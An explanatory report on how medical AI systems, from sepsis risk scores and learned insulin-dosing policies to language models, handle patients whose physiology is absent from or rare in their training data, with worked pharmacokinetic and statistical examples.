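# Medical AI Advice Without a Clinician for Patients Unlike Those in the Training Data

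## How medical AI systems produce advice, and what they learn from

Clinical decision support is software that turns information about a patient into advice on diagnosis, treatment or dose. Such programs date from the 1970s. Traditionally, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, the software matches a patient's characteristics against a store of medical knowledge and shows the result to a clinician, who decides what to do with it. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US government's office for health information technology, lists three components: medical knowledge in a form a computer can use, facts about the individual patient, and a system that combines the two. An older official page, *The Basics*, includes patients among the recipients of the advice, so its definition does not require a doctor in between.

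Experts wrote the rules of older systems, and a reader could trace a rule back to its evidence. Challen (2019) pointed out in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* that the behaviour of a machine-learning program depends on its training data, and that its accuracy suffers when those data do not adequately represent the patient. An expert can write an exception for kidney failure into a rule without having records of such patients, but a program that learns from examples needs those records to learn the exception.

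### Four kinds of system

A **risk model** takes in a patient's hospital record and returns a number. One widely used example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Every 15 minutes, the model computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient in the emergency department or on the wards. It learned from past records which combinations of values tended to precede sepsis. A high score triggers an alert, but the model doesn't recommend treatment, so a nurse or doctor decides what to do. Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

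A **learned dosing policy** goes further and recommends a dose. It is usually built with reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the actions that bring the most reward over time. The program works through records of past treatment step by step. Each step has a patient state and the dose a clinician gave, and a reward follows sooner or later. A 2020 review, *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, describes a policy for sepsis in which the state included laboratory values and vital signs. Each step had 25 options, which combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward came at the end, if the patient survived.

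A newer policy, GLUCOSE, covers the first day after heart surgery. Every hour it uses more than 70 measurements to recommend an insulin dose, aiming to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained it entirely on old records. GLUCOSE has never been used to dose a patient, so all its direct evidence about a dose comes from cases where a clinician chose to give it. Its developers want a silent run in a hospital, and then a clinical trial, before anyone relies on it.

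An **automated dosing device** carries out its own advice. In automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a control algorithm predicts the level over roughly the next 30 to 60 minutes, and a pump adjusts the insulin, commonly every five minutes. Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, found that most current devices combine a predictive model with rule-based safety limits. Much of the knowledge in these devices therefore comes from their engineers, along with settings chosen to suit the user. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New-Onset Type 1 Diabetes* explains that the Omnipod 5, for instance, adjusts insulin to reach a glucose target between 110 and 150 mg/dL. Some devices also adapt to the wearer. The iLet Bionic Pancreas, for example, starts from body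 weight alone and adapts from there.

The device has limited information about the patient. Its sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells rather than in blood, and *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* notes that the signal lags when glucose changes fast, after a meal or during exercise. A glucose reading also doesn't directly measure how well the kidneys or liver are working.

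A **language model** takes in text and returns text. It has learned from an enormous amount of writing, so what it has learned about kidneys is mostly what people have written about them. It receives facts about a particular patient only if someone types them in or connects a medical record, and even then it may not use them. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 language models for this problem. In one example, the rule is to reduce the dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. The patient is a 73-year-old man with a clearance of 52 mL/min, so the rule does not apply to him. A model that reduces his dose anyway has linked "weak kidneys" with "less tramadol" and ignored his actual clearance.

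The benchmark also contains pairs of cases that differ in a detail about the patient that determines whether the rule applies. Across the 28 models, scores on the fixed questions consistently overstated performance on these pairs. Models built for medicine had no consistent advantage.

### The training distribution, and what a held-out test measures

All of these systems except hand-written rules draw on past cases or texts. For a model that learns from patient records, the training distribution is the range and combinations of patient values in those records, and how often each occurs. Desman and colleagues, for example, describe the patients whose data were used to develop GLUCOSE. All 6,148 had heart surgery at a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2008 and 2019. Their median age was 68, only 33 had type 1 diabetes, and 131 (2.1%) had end-stage kidney disease.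 The researchers excluded anyone who died within 24 hours of reaching intensive care, which is reasonable for a study of glucose control but removes some of the sickest patients from the data.

Developers normally set aside part of the data before training and test the finished model on it. Here, 5,228 patients were used for training and 920 for testing. This test exposes a model that has merely memorised its training cases. But the held-out patients come from the same hospital and years and met the same selection rules, so whatever is rare in the training set is also rare in the test set.

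Average error on a test is the error for each group of patients, weighted by that group's share of the test. If a dosing model is off by 0.90 units of insulin for most patients and by 2.70 units for the 2.1% with end-stage kidney disease, the overall average is 0.94 units, and few people reading the results would notice the larger error. A group missing from the test has a weight of zero, so the model could give its members any dose without changing the test score.

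External validation, which tests a model on patients from somewhere else, is a harder test. Desman and colleagues asked two senior endocrinologists to work out the best hourly insulin doses for a few patients in hindsight, then measured how far GLUCOSE's doses were from theirs. The average gap was 0.90 units for patients from the original hospital and 1.90 units for patients from a separate database of US hospitals. The gap for the clinicians who had treated these patients also grew, from 1.97 units to 2.24, so GLUCOSE was still closer to the endocrinologists' doses, but by much less. With only ten patients from each source, this is weak evidence. It is weaker still for people with end-stage kidney disease, because a random sample of ten patients from the development data would include none of them about 80% of the time.

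The drop is not always that large. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports that another insulin policy, for type 2 diabetes, had an error of 1.10 units on internal patients and 1.20 on external ones.

The sepsis model has the longer record. Researchers score such models by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random sepsis case above a random non-sepsis case. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* collects outside tests in which the first version of the Epic model scored from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Wong and colleagues found that the second version scored 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests.

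This is a real improvement, but all four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before switching it on, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge how it would perform without this step. Even after the adjustment, it did worse at the two sites made up only of large referral centres, where cases tend to be more complex. The score cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so the same score meant different things at different sites.

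External validation is also limited because most patients at another hospital are ordinary too. Of the 649 people in the external validation group for GLUCOSE, 17 had end-stage kidney disease. Good results in that group are a reason to trust the model with typical patients elsewhere, but they provide little evidence about how well it works for unusual patients at any hospital.

### What sets a dose

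Clearance, the volume of blood or plasma freed of a drug per unit of time, helps explain why an unusual body needs an unusual dose. The kidneys and liver do most of the clearing, and their contributions add up. StatPearls, an online medical reference, gives the example of a drug for which the kidneys clear 20 mL of plasma a minute and the liver 5, for a total of 25. If this patient's kidneys stopped working, total clearance would fall to 5 mL a minute.

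The volume of distribution relates the total amount of drug in the body to its concentration in the plasma (StatPearls, *Volume of Distribution*). It need not match any physical space. When a drug moves out of the blood and into the tissues, little remains in the plasma, so its volume of distribution can be larger than the volume of the patient's body.

Half-life is the time the body takes to halve a drug's concentration. A larger volume of distribution lengthens it, and a higher clearance shortens it. Half-life also determines how quickly a drug builds up. In a patient taking regular doses, the drug reaches half of its eventual level after one half-life, three quarters after two, and close to all of it after four or five, according to StatPearls' *Elimination Half-Life of Drugs*. The level then holds steady because the drug leaves the body as fast as it enters.

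When waiting that long would be dangerous, a doctor can start with a loading dose, a larger first dose that fills the volume of distribution at once. Maintenance doses then replace what the body clears. The first dose depends mainly on the volume of distribution and later doses depend on clearance, so a patient with failing kidneys can need a fairly normal first dose and far smaller ones afterwards.

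In everyday practice, clinicians estimate kidney function instead of directly measuring how fast a patient clears a drug. Standard equations calculate the estimate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles release and the kidneys remove. A high level suggests that the kidneys are removing too little. The equations assume that creatinine has had time to reach a stable level for the patient's current kidney function, which *Augmented renal clearance* describes as a basic limitation in unstable patients. When kidneys fail suddenly, creatinine takes time to build up, so the blood test at first makes kidney function look better than it is. During that time, the equations may misstate how fast the body is clearing a drug, as *Renal Dose-Adjustment Concordance in Critically Ill Patients with AKI and CKD* warns.

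Cutting every dose at the first suspicion of trouble is not safe. For serious infections, *Antimicrobial Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Considerations in Special Populations* weighs the risk of a drug building up to toxic levels against the risk of giving too little antibiotic in the early hours, when it matters most.

### A patient at home

In this report, advice is "unsupervised" if it reaches the patient, or is carried out, before any clinician has checked it. In machine learning, the word instead describes a program that learns from data without labelled answers. The sepsis model's advice is supervised, because its alerts go to hospital staff, who decide what to do. An insulin pump acts unsupervised when it makes its five-minute adjustments with no clinician watching. A language model's advice can be either, depending on whether a clinician or a patient is using it.

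A hypothetical 66-year-old patient lives alone and takes furosemide (a diuretic) and losartan (for blood pressure). For the past week she has also taken an over-the-counter anti-inflammatory for her back. The three together can injure the kidneys, and hers have just failed, but she has noticed only that she feels sick and passes very little urine. She asks a language model on her phone how much to take of another medicine. Her body used to clear this medicine at 25 mL a minute, like the drug in the StatPearls example, but now clears it at not much more than 5. Her last blood test, from three weeks ago, showed normal creatinine.

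If she typed that her kidneys had failed, she might well get a sensible warning. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, the models' mistakes were worst when a patient's details should have ruled out a familiar warning, which suggests that they give such warnings more readily than they withhold them. But she doesn't know about her kidneys, so a person or a system has to infer the problem from her list of medicines. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) included a written case with the same three types of drug. None of the three models it tested connected the medicines to the kidney injury and then to the reduced clearance of a drug, though this was only one case, and a hard one. A learned dosing policy would be no better able to detect the injury if its only evidence about her kidneys were the old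 blood test, because those results make her look like an ordinary patient.

Her case raises three questions. Is the advice right for someone whose clearance has dropped to about a fifth of what it was? If the advice is wrong, can the system detect that it has no good basis for an answer? If the system can't, does anyone catch the mistake before she takes the tablets?

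## What it means for a patient's physiology to be absent from the training data

A woman whose kidneys have just failed would look ordinary to a system trained on hospital records. A man who weighs 250 kg is unfamiliar in a much simpler way, because the records may include nobody that heavy. Either patient could get a wrong dose, but checking whether each input falls within the recorded range would flag only the man.

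Call the information that a system receives about a patient *x*, and the right answer, such as the right dose, *y*. A patient's physiology can be absent from the training data in four ways:

- Out-of-range value: at least one input in x lies below the lowest or above the highest value in the training data.
- Unrecorded combination: every input lies within its recorded range, but no training patient had a similar set of values together.
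- Missing variable: something the system never receives changes the right answer, so two patients with the same x need different y.
- Changed relation: x is familiar, but the right answer for it is no longer the one that the training data supported.

A patient is out of distribution if one of their values falls outside the range in the training data, or if the data doesn't include their combination of values. Anyone who holds the training data can check for both. A patient can also differ because the model lacks a variable that affects the outcome, or because the inputs relate to the outcome differently in that patient. Either problem changes the link between the inputs (x) and the outcome (y), even if nothing in x looks unusual. The woman with failing kidneys is an example of a missing variable, because the model doesn't have her current kidney clearance.

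Statisticians have related terms for whole populations. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, define covariate shift as a change in how often each x occurs, while the relation between x and y stays the same. In concept shift, the relation changes while the frequency of each x stays the same.

A population can shift without any patient being absent. If a hospital's patients are older on average than the training patients, that is a covariate shift, even if the training data include plenty of people of every age. Researchers often blur this distinction when they build tests. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) count patients as out-of-distribution if they come from a population with a different distribution of input features. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) trained models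 on intensive care patients over 70 and treated everyone else as out-of-distribution. This test is convenient, but it puts a 69-year-old outside the data and a 71-year-old inside, though their bodies may hardly differ. When choosing a dose, it matters more whether the training data include anyone much like the patient.

*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) warns that the prediction rule may need to change even when only the inputs have shifted and the relation between x and y has not. Suppose the right dose follows the same curve for everyone as clearance rises, but a model has fitted a straight line to patients with clearances between 60 and 120 mL/min. The line may be close enough for those patients but far off for someone with a clearance of 15 mL/min.

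### Ordinary values in an unrecorded combination

Suppose two laboratory values tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, and each is expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below its average. If the values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 95% of patients lie between −2 and 2 on each. One patient has the values (2, 2) and another has (2, −2). The two patients are equally ordinary when each value is considered separately.

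Patients who score 2 on the first value average 1.6 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A patient at (2, 2) is therefore two thirds of a standard deviation above that average, while a patient at (2, −2) is six standard deviations below it.

The Mahalanobis distance turns this into a single number for any number of variables. Its square is:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

μ contains the average of each variable, so x − μ is how far the patient is from average on each one. Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to deviations in directions where patients differ more. The superscript T turns the column of deviations into a row so that the multiplication gives one number.

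For two standardised values a and b with correlation r, the formula becomes:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

For (2, 2), this gives (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or about 4.4. For (2, −2), it gives (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, which is 40. The middle term causes this difference by lowering the distance when both values deviate in the expected direction and raising it when they don't. If the two variables were unrelated, both patients would score 8.

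*Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods* (Kutsal Mergen and Karahan, 2025) uses a cut-off of 5.991. If the values are normally distributed, 95% of people fall below that cut-off, about 11% would be farther out than the patient at (2, 2), and only about one in 500 million would be farther out than the patient at (2, −2).

Kutsal Mergen and Karahan also simulated two blood tests for iron. When the correlation between the tests was 0.8, checking each result against its own normal range missed about a third of the people whom the Mahalanobis distance flagged. They treated the distance as the correct answer, so the figure measures how often the two methods disagree, not which is better at finding illness.

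*Normocalcemic Hyperparathyroidism* (Schini, Jacques and colleagues, 2020) applied the distance to blood calcium and parathyroid hormone, which regulates calcium, in 6,280 people referred for bone scans. In 76 of them, each result was within the laboratory's normal range, but the combination was outside the cut-off.

Those 76 people were unusual but not absent, because they were in the data that set the cut-off. A patient can also be absent from the data and still get a typical score. For example, a dataset of newborns and adults might have an average weight of 35 kg. A 35 kg child would then score zero on weight, the most typical score possible, even though nobody like her is in the data. A high score also doesn't show its own cause. *Conservation of physiological dysregulation signatures of aging across primates* notes that it can come from unusual values or from unusual combinations of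 values. In the example above, a patient at (6.3, 5) also scores about 40, but because both values are extreme. Some detectors of unfamiliar patients use this distance, so they have the same problems.

When a model uses many variables, almost every patient has an exact combination of values that is new to it. Dividing each of the 70-odd measurements that GLUCOSE uses into just "high" and "low" gives over a billion trillion possible combinations, far more than its 6,148 patients could cover. So somebody has to decide which variables matter for the answer and how close a match has to be.

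A flawed choice of patients can leave a combination of traits out of the training data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company had samples from sick patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A program could separate the two groups almost perfectly, perhaps just by detecting signs of age. The data included older men and healthy men but hardly any healthy older men, the people the test most needed to clear.

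### Familiar inputs and a different right answer

A missing variable can cause harm even when the training data include people with the trait it would record. Among 100 patients with identical x, 95 might need 100 mg of a drug a day, while the other five lack an enzyme that breaks it down and need 20 mg. A model that learns the average will recommend 96 mg to all of them, which is close enough for the 95 but almost five times the dose the other five need.

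At another clinic, 40 out of 100 such patients lack the enzyme, so the average correct dose is 68 mg. The relation between x and y has changed, although the drug works the same way at both clinics. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a paper on predicting cancer recurrence, lists such unobserved factors among the causes of concept shift. Butler and colleagues add that a changed mechanism, a hidden factor and a biased selection of patients can look the same in the statistics but need different remedies.

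A missing variable and a changed relation therefore overlap. One way to separate them is to ask whether recording the variable from the start would have solved the problem. It would have for the enzyme, because the training data include both kinds of patient, but not for a disease that first appeared after the data were complete. Butler and colleagues also give the example of changed definitions. When doctors redefined sepsis, they shifted the emphasis from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, so the same patient could count as septic under one definition and not the other.

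*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift for any learning system, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. The system needs new examples labeled with the new correct answers.

A missing variable sometimes affects the other inputs enough to be detected through them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) tested detectors on intensive care records in which no input directly showed whether a patient was on a ventilator or a blood-filtering machine. Most of the detectors still scored patients on these machines as more unusual than others, because very sick people differ in many ways at once. The woman at home provides few inputs that could reflect a missing variable in this way, apart from her list of medicines.

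### A new hospital, a small group and a bad reading

A change of hospital can cause any of the four cases, but it may cause none. Butler and colleagues sort the differences between hospitals into changes in the patients, changes in how staff measure and select them, and changes in what the recorded terms mean. In their fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital because the two sites use different monitoring equipment, which would give different readings for the same patient. The investigators first assume that the patients are different and reweight the data to match, but this barely helps because the hospital needed to calibrate its readings.

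A group is under-represented when it is in the data but small, like the 33 people with type 1 diabetes and the 131 with end-stage kidney disease in the data behind GLUCOSE. A model can learn something from 131 people, though perhaps not much. If the two conditions were unrelated, the expected number of patients with both would be less than one. Diabetes damages kidneys, so the true number may be higher, but two small groups can easily have no patients in common. There is no agreed number below which a group counts as nearly absent.

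A faulty measurement can make an ordinary body look unusual. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) separates the patient's actual anatomy from the image of it, so that a change in patients can be distinguished from a change in scanners. The same distinction applies to dosing. A recorded weight of 250 kg could belong to a very heavy man or to a 25 kg child whose nurse typed an extra zero. The value is out of range for the software in either case, but the man needs a dose suited to his body, whereas the child's record needs to be corrected.

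### Hard cases

An extreme body weight can be outside the range recorded in the training data. Even when it is well within that range, body composition can be a missing variable, because weight alone doesn't show how much of the body is fat. Body fat affects how some drugs spread through the body, so a muscular man of 150 kg and a man of 150 kg with severe obesity can need different doses.

High altitude is harder to classify. Healthy people who live at around 4,000 metres often have oxygen saturations in the high 80s, a level at which a sea-level hospital might give oxygen. Such readings are common in hospital records because sick people have them, so the value itself is within range. Altitude is a missing variable because the system doesn't receive it. If it did, and all the training patients lived near sea level, 4,000 metres would be an out-of-range value. The model still wouldn't have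 learned anything about life at that height, but the altitude would show that the patient was unlike those in the training data.

An endurance athlete may have a resting heart rate of 40. Hospital records contain the same rate, mostly from people who take drugs that slow the heart or have a fault in its electrical system. If the AI receives little other information, the athlete's training is a missing variable. If it also receives her age, normal blood pressure and empty list of medicines, these details may form an unrecorded combination, because healthy young athletes rarely spend long in hospital.

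Pregnancy changes how to interpret creatinine, a common measure of kidney function. The kidneys filter much more blood than usual, so creatinine normally falls, and a level that would be unremarkable in a woman who isn't pregnant can be a sign of kidney trouble. A system with no record of the pregnancy is missing a variable. If the pregnancy is recorded but the system was trained only on people who weren't pregnant, that variable has a value that never appeared in the training data.

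Patients with a left ventricular assist device, a pump that helps a failing heart, can fall under any of the four cases, depending on what the system receives. The pump pushes blood in a steady flow, which weakens or removes the pulse. *Clinical Evaluation of Doppler Blood Pressure Measurement in Continuous-Flow LVAD Patients* (Kahraman, Oguz and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 people with these pumps and found that 75% had no pulse an examiner could feel. Standard automatic blood pressure cuffs rely on the pulse, so they are often inaccurate in these patients or give no reading.

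The effect of a missing reading depends on how the software handles it. When Ulmer and colleagues prepared intensive care records for their models, they replaced missing values with the average. Under that rule, a pump patient whose blood pressure cuff failed would appear to have average blood pressure. Their models also received the number of measurements, which might have revealed the problem, but a system without that input would have no indication of it.

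In most hospital records, a heart rhythm with a pulse of zero means cardiac arrest, but the same two inputs can be normal for a patient with a heart pump who is sitting up and talking. *A multidisciplinary approach for the emergency care of patients*, a guide to these devices, warns that the heart rate on an electrocardiogram can differ from the pulse. The pump is better described as a missing variable than as a changed relation between the inputs, because telling the AI system about it removes the contradiction. If the training data had no pump patients, though, the pump itself would be outside the range of that data.

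*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on written cases, including one of a toddler on dialysis. She is two years old, weighs 10 kg and has acute kidney and liver failure. A machine is filtering her blood at a high rate, and she is still producing urine. For a model trained on adults, her age and weight would be out of range. Data from a children's intensive care unit might include each of these features, but few children would have all of them, so the combination may be unrecorded. The combination matters for an antibiotic dose because both the machine and her own kidneys are clearing the drug.

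Pulse oximeters are the most disputed case. They estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, usually at a fingertip, and they tend to read too high in people with dark skin. A patient whose true saturation is 88% might get a reading of 93%. Low oxygen is one of the most familiar problems in medicine, so judging by his body, the training data includes patients like him and the only problem is a faulty measurement.

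Unlike a typing error, this fault affects some groups more than others. A model trained mostly on light-skinned patients has learned what an oxygen reading of 93% means for them, but the same reading is more worrying in this man. Skin tone is a missing variable because the system doesn't receive it, and the small number of dark-skinned patients in the data would also count as under-representation. Adding the patient's race to the inputs would only partly help, because skin tone varies widely within any racial category. A blood sample that measures oxygen directly would solve the problem for this patient.

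### What "absent" means for a language model

Developers of a model trained on patient records can count how many of those patients had a heart pump. Outsiders can't do this for the leading language models, because their developers don't publish the training text. Unlike a model trained on records, a language model could also learn that patients with heart pumps may have no pulse from one sentence saying so, without any patient's data.

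*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that GPT models did relatively well on rare heart conditions, and suggests that similar material was probably in their training data. That remains a guess without access to the training text. In the same study, a model suggested a large volume of fluid for a patient with acute kidney injury after heart failure, even though extra fluid can be dangerous for a failing heart and neither condition is rare in medical writing.

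A wrong answer about an unusual patient is poor evidence that the training text lacked such patients, because the model may have learned the relevant fact and failed to use it. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested for this across four kinds of clinical reasoning and found that models repeatedly failed even when they had the background knowledge. Those models are old, but *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* contains a similar failure from 2026. In the tramadol example, the medical model Lingshu-32B restated the rule about weak kidneys but applied it to "moderate" impairment, omitting the cut-off that ruled this patient out.

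Asking a model for the fact by itself can help separate these explanations. If the model gives the right cut-off when asked directly but doesn't use it in the case, the fact was not absent from the training data. If it can't give the cut-off, the training data may have lacked it or the model may not have retained it, and an outsider can't tell which.

Being rare in the training text is different from being unknown to medicine. A well-established fact may appear in only a few specialist papers, and a subject can fill millions of pages before anyone has the answer, as Covid-19 did in early 2020. Most drug trials have long left out pregnant women, so for many medicines no text contains the best dose in pregnancy. Even the heart pump study by Kahraman and colleagues included only one woman among its 32 patients.

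The toddler is somewhere in between. There are published models of how sick children clear her antibiotic, and the answer was supposed to be based on one. But Hambrick and colleagues describe the evidence on dosing such patients as scarce, and they had to agree on reference answers among themselves. Across their three cases, which also included an older child and an adult, Claude's doses matched the group's reading of the research 69% of the time and a standard hospital drug reference 28% of the time. Claude's doses were the same in both comparisons, so part of the apparent error comes from disagreement between the group and the drug reference about the right dose.

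Gaps in medical knowledge can't explain all of the disagreement between the AI systems and the researchers. OpenEvidence, a system built on medical literature, matched the researchers' answers 94% of the time, while Google's Gemini matched them 28% of the time on the same questions. Both were free versions from mid-2025. Whatever the reason for Gemini's low score, a system with good access to the literature could reach most of the researchers' answers.

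Giving the model the right paper may be enough if a fact is known but rare in the training data. If the answer is unknown, someone has to measure the drug in the patient's blood and adjust the dose, as 98% of the responses in the study recommended.

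## What different models compute for patients outside their data

Most models have no built-in way to withhold an output for an unfamiliar patient. Software that calculates a dose from clearance will return a dose for a clearance of 10 mL/min even if nobody in the training data had a clearance that low. That dose depends heavily on the type of model.

Suppose the right daily dose of a drug is 10 mg for every mL/min of clearance. The training patients have clearances spread evenly from 40 to 120 mL/min, and their records contain the right doses, from 400 to 1,200 mg. A new patient has failing kidneys and a clearance of 10 mL/min, so he needs 100 mg.

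### Trees, lines and networks

A decision tree sorts patients into small groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether clearance is below 80, and then whether it is below 60. For each patient, the tree predicts the average dose of the training patients in the same group. If the lowest group covers clearances from 40 to 42, its average is 410 mg. The new patient falls on the same side of every question as someone with a clearance of 41, so he also gets 410 mg, about four times what he needs.

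He would get the same dose with a clearance of 30 or 1. Random forests, which average many trees, and gradient boosting, which adds them up, have the same limit, because each tree's output stops changing once clearance falls below the tree's lowest threshold. Other inputs, such as age, can still change the dose.

A linear model fits a straight line to the data and extends it beyond their range. In this example it finds the slope of 10 and gives the new patient 100 mg, which is exactly right. This result depends on the true rule being the same straight line both within the data and below 40.

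If doctors never give more than 800 mg of the drug, every training patient with a clearance above 80 gets 800 mg. The best-fitting line is then shallower, at 300 mg plus 5 mg for every mL/min of clearance. It is never more than 100 mg off for a training patient, but it predicts 350 mg for the new patient, which is hardly better than the tree's prediction.

Or suppose there is no upper limit, but the drug doesn't work at all below 400 mg. The training data would be the same, because nobody in it needed less than that. The line still gives 100 mg, which would now have no effect, and the tree happens to be right.

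| The true rule | Right dose at 10 mL/min | Tree | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg per mL/min throughout | 100 mg | about 400 mg | 100 mg |
| The same, but never above 800 mg | 100 mg | about 400 mg | 350 mg |
| The same, but never below 400 mg | 400 mg | about 400 mg | 100 mg |

The rules in the top and bottom rows produce identical training data, so no learning method could distinguish between them using the records alone. Someone has to supply the pharmacology needed to choose between them.

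A neural network can behave like either model within the data. A common type, the ReLU network, is made of many simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If clearance is the only input, the graph of the network's dose against clearance is a line with bends, and it is straight beyond the outermost bend. The slope of that last stretch may depend on only a few patients near the edge of the data.

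For instance, two networks might both give the right dose down to a clearance of 45, below which one has a slope of 6 and the other a slope of 14. At a clearance of 40, each is off by only 20 mg. If those slopes continue, the first network gives the new patient 240 mg and the second gives minus 40 mg.

### Confidence far from the data

Many medical models choose between classes, such as "will die in hospital" and "will survive", and give a probability. A ReLU network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes and scores s₁ and s₂, the probability of the first class is:

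p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input far enough brings one class's probability arbitrarily close to 1. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the inputs. Scaling an input moves it along a straight line, which cannot return to a convex region after leaving it, so the input eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, and unless two classes share exactly the same rates, the gap between the top two scores grows without limit. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the top class a probability of 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

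The network's confidence grows as patients get further from the training data, without any more information about them. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, doesn't prevent this because the gap between the scores still grows. Logistic regression has the same problem, since its score is linear everywhere. A decision tree keeps whatever confidence it had at the edge of the training data.

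*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) showed that scaling a single one of a patient's values can have the same effect as multiplying all of them by the same factor. This is a more realistic case, since it resembles a patient with one extreme laboratory result. The paper also studied groups of networks, using disagreement between the members to measure uncertainty. As the value grows, this uncertainty settles at a fixed level, which can be high or low, so it is no higher for a patient far outside the data than for one who is closer. The proof assumes that every input affects every class's score in the outermost region, and it doesn't cover categorical inputs such as sex or diagnosis.

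These proofs describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but patients' measurements stay within a limited range. Developers commonly express each input as the number of standard deviations from its average. On that scale, the training patients in the dosing example run from about −1.7 to 1.7, the new patient is at −3.0, and a clearance of zero, the lowest possible value, is at −3.5. The proofs don't establish how confident a network will be that close to its data. They are more relevant to corrupted records. When Ulmer and colleagues multiplied single values in intensive care records by factors of up to 10,000, most of their classifiers became more confident.

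Some designs avoid or reduce overconfidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, whose output depends on the distance to stored examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network that dominates the other classes far from the data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that a transformer built for tables of patient data was far less overconfident than two other network designs.

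When a model predicts a dose, no output is equivalent to "equal probabilities". For a patient outside its data, a distance-based model that learned corrections to the average dose would move towards that average, which is 800 mg in the dosing example. For the patient who needs 100 mg, that is worse than the tree's answer.

### Treatments that few patients received

A learned dosing policy can make mistakes even for a patient like those in its training data, if it recommends a treatment that such patients rarely received. For each patient state, the policy picks the treatment with the highest estimated value, and an estimate based on a few patients can be high by chance.

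In a hypothetical state with 25 possible treatments, the usual one went to 400 patients, of whom 80% survived. Each of the other 24 went to three patients and has a true survival rate of 60%. The chance that all three patients survive on a given one of these treatments is 0.6³, or about 22%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 24 is over 99%. A program that picks the treatment with the highest observed survival rate will therefore almost always recommend a worse one.

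A program learning from old records can't try an overrated treatment and see it fail, as a program learning a game could with an overrated move. The error also spreads backwards, because the value of each step includes the best value available at the next one. A single treatment that looks good by luck therefore makes the states that lead to it look better too. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) describes exploring unvisited states as intrinsically unfeasible in this kind of learning, and tries to get around the limit with a model that generates patient states. But that model was trained on the same records, so its predictions are based on little evidence for treatments that rarely appear in them.

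The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, a 2018 system for treating sepsis. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that a clustering method sorts patients' measurements into 750 states, so that similar records share a state. In each state, the policy chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. Each step lasts four hours, and the reward is survival at 90 days. Every new patient is assigned a state, so the policy treats a patient who resembles none of the 750 groups like those in the nearest one.

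The AI Clinician's developers knew about the danger of rare treatments. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) say that they limited the policy to decisions that clinicians made relatively often. They report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the clinicians' decisions matched the recommended treatment, and conclude that the system doesn't suggest treatments that clinicians almost never gave. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, at most 5% did. If few patients passed through such a state, the recommendation could depend on a handful of them.

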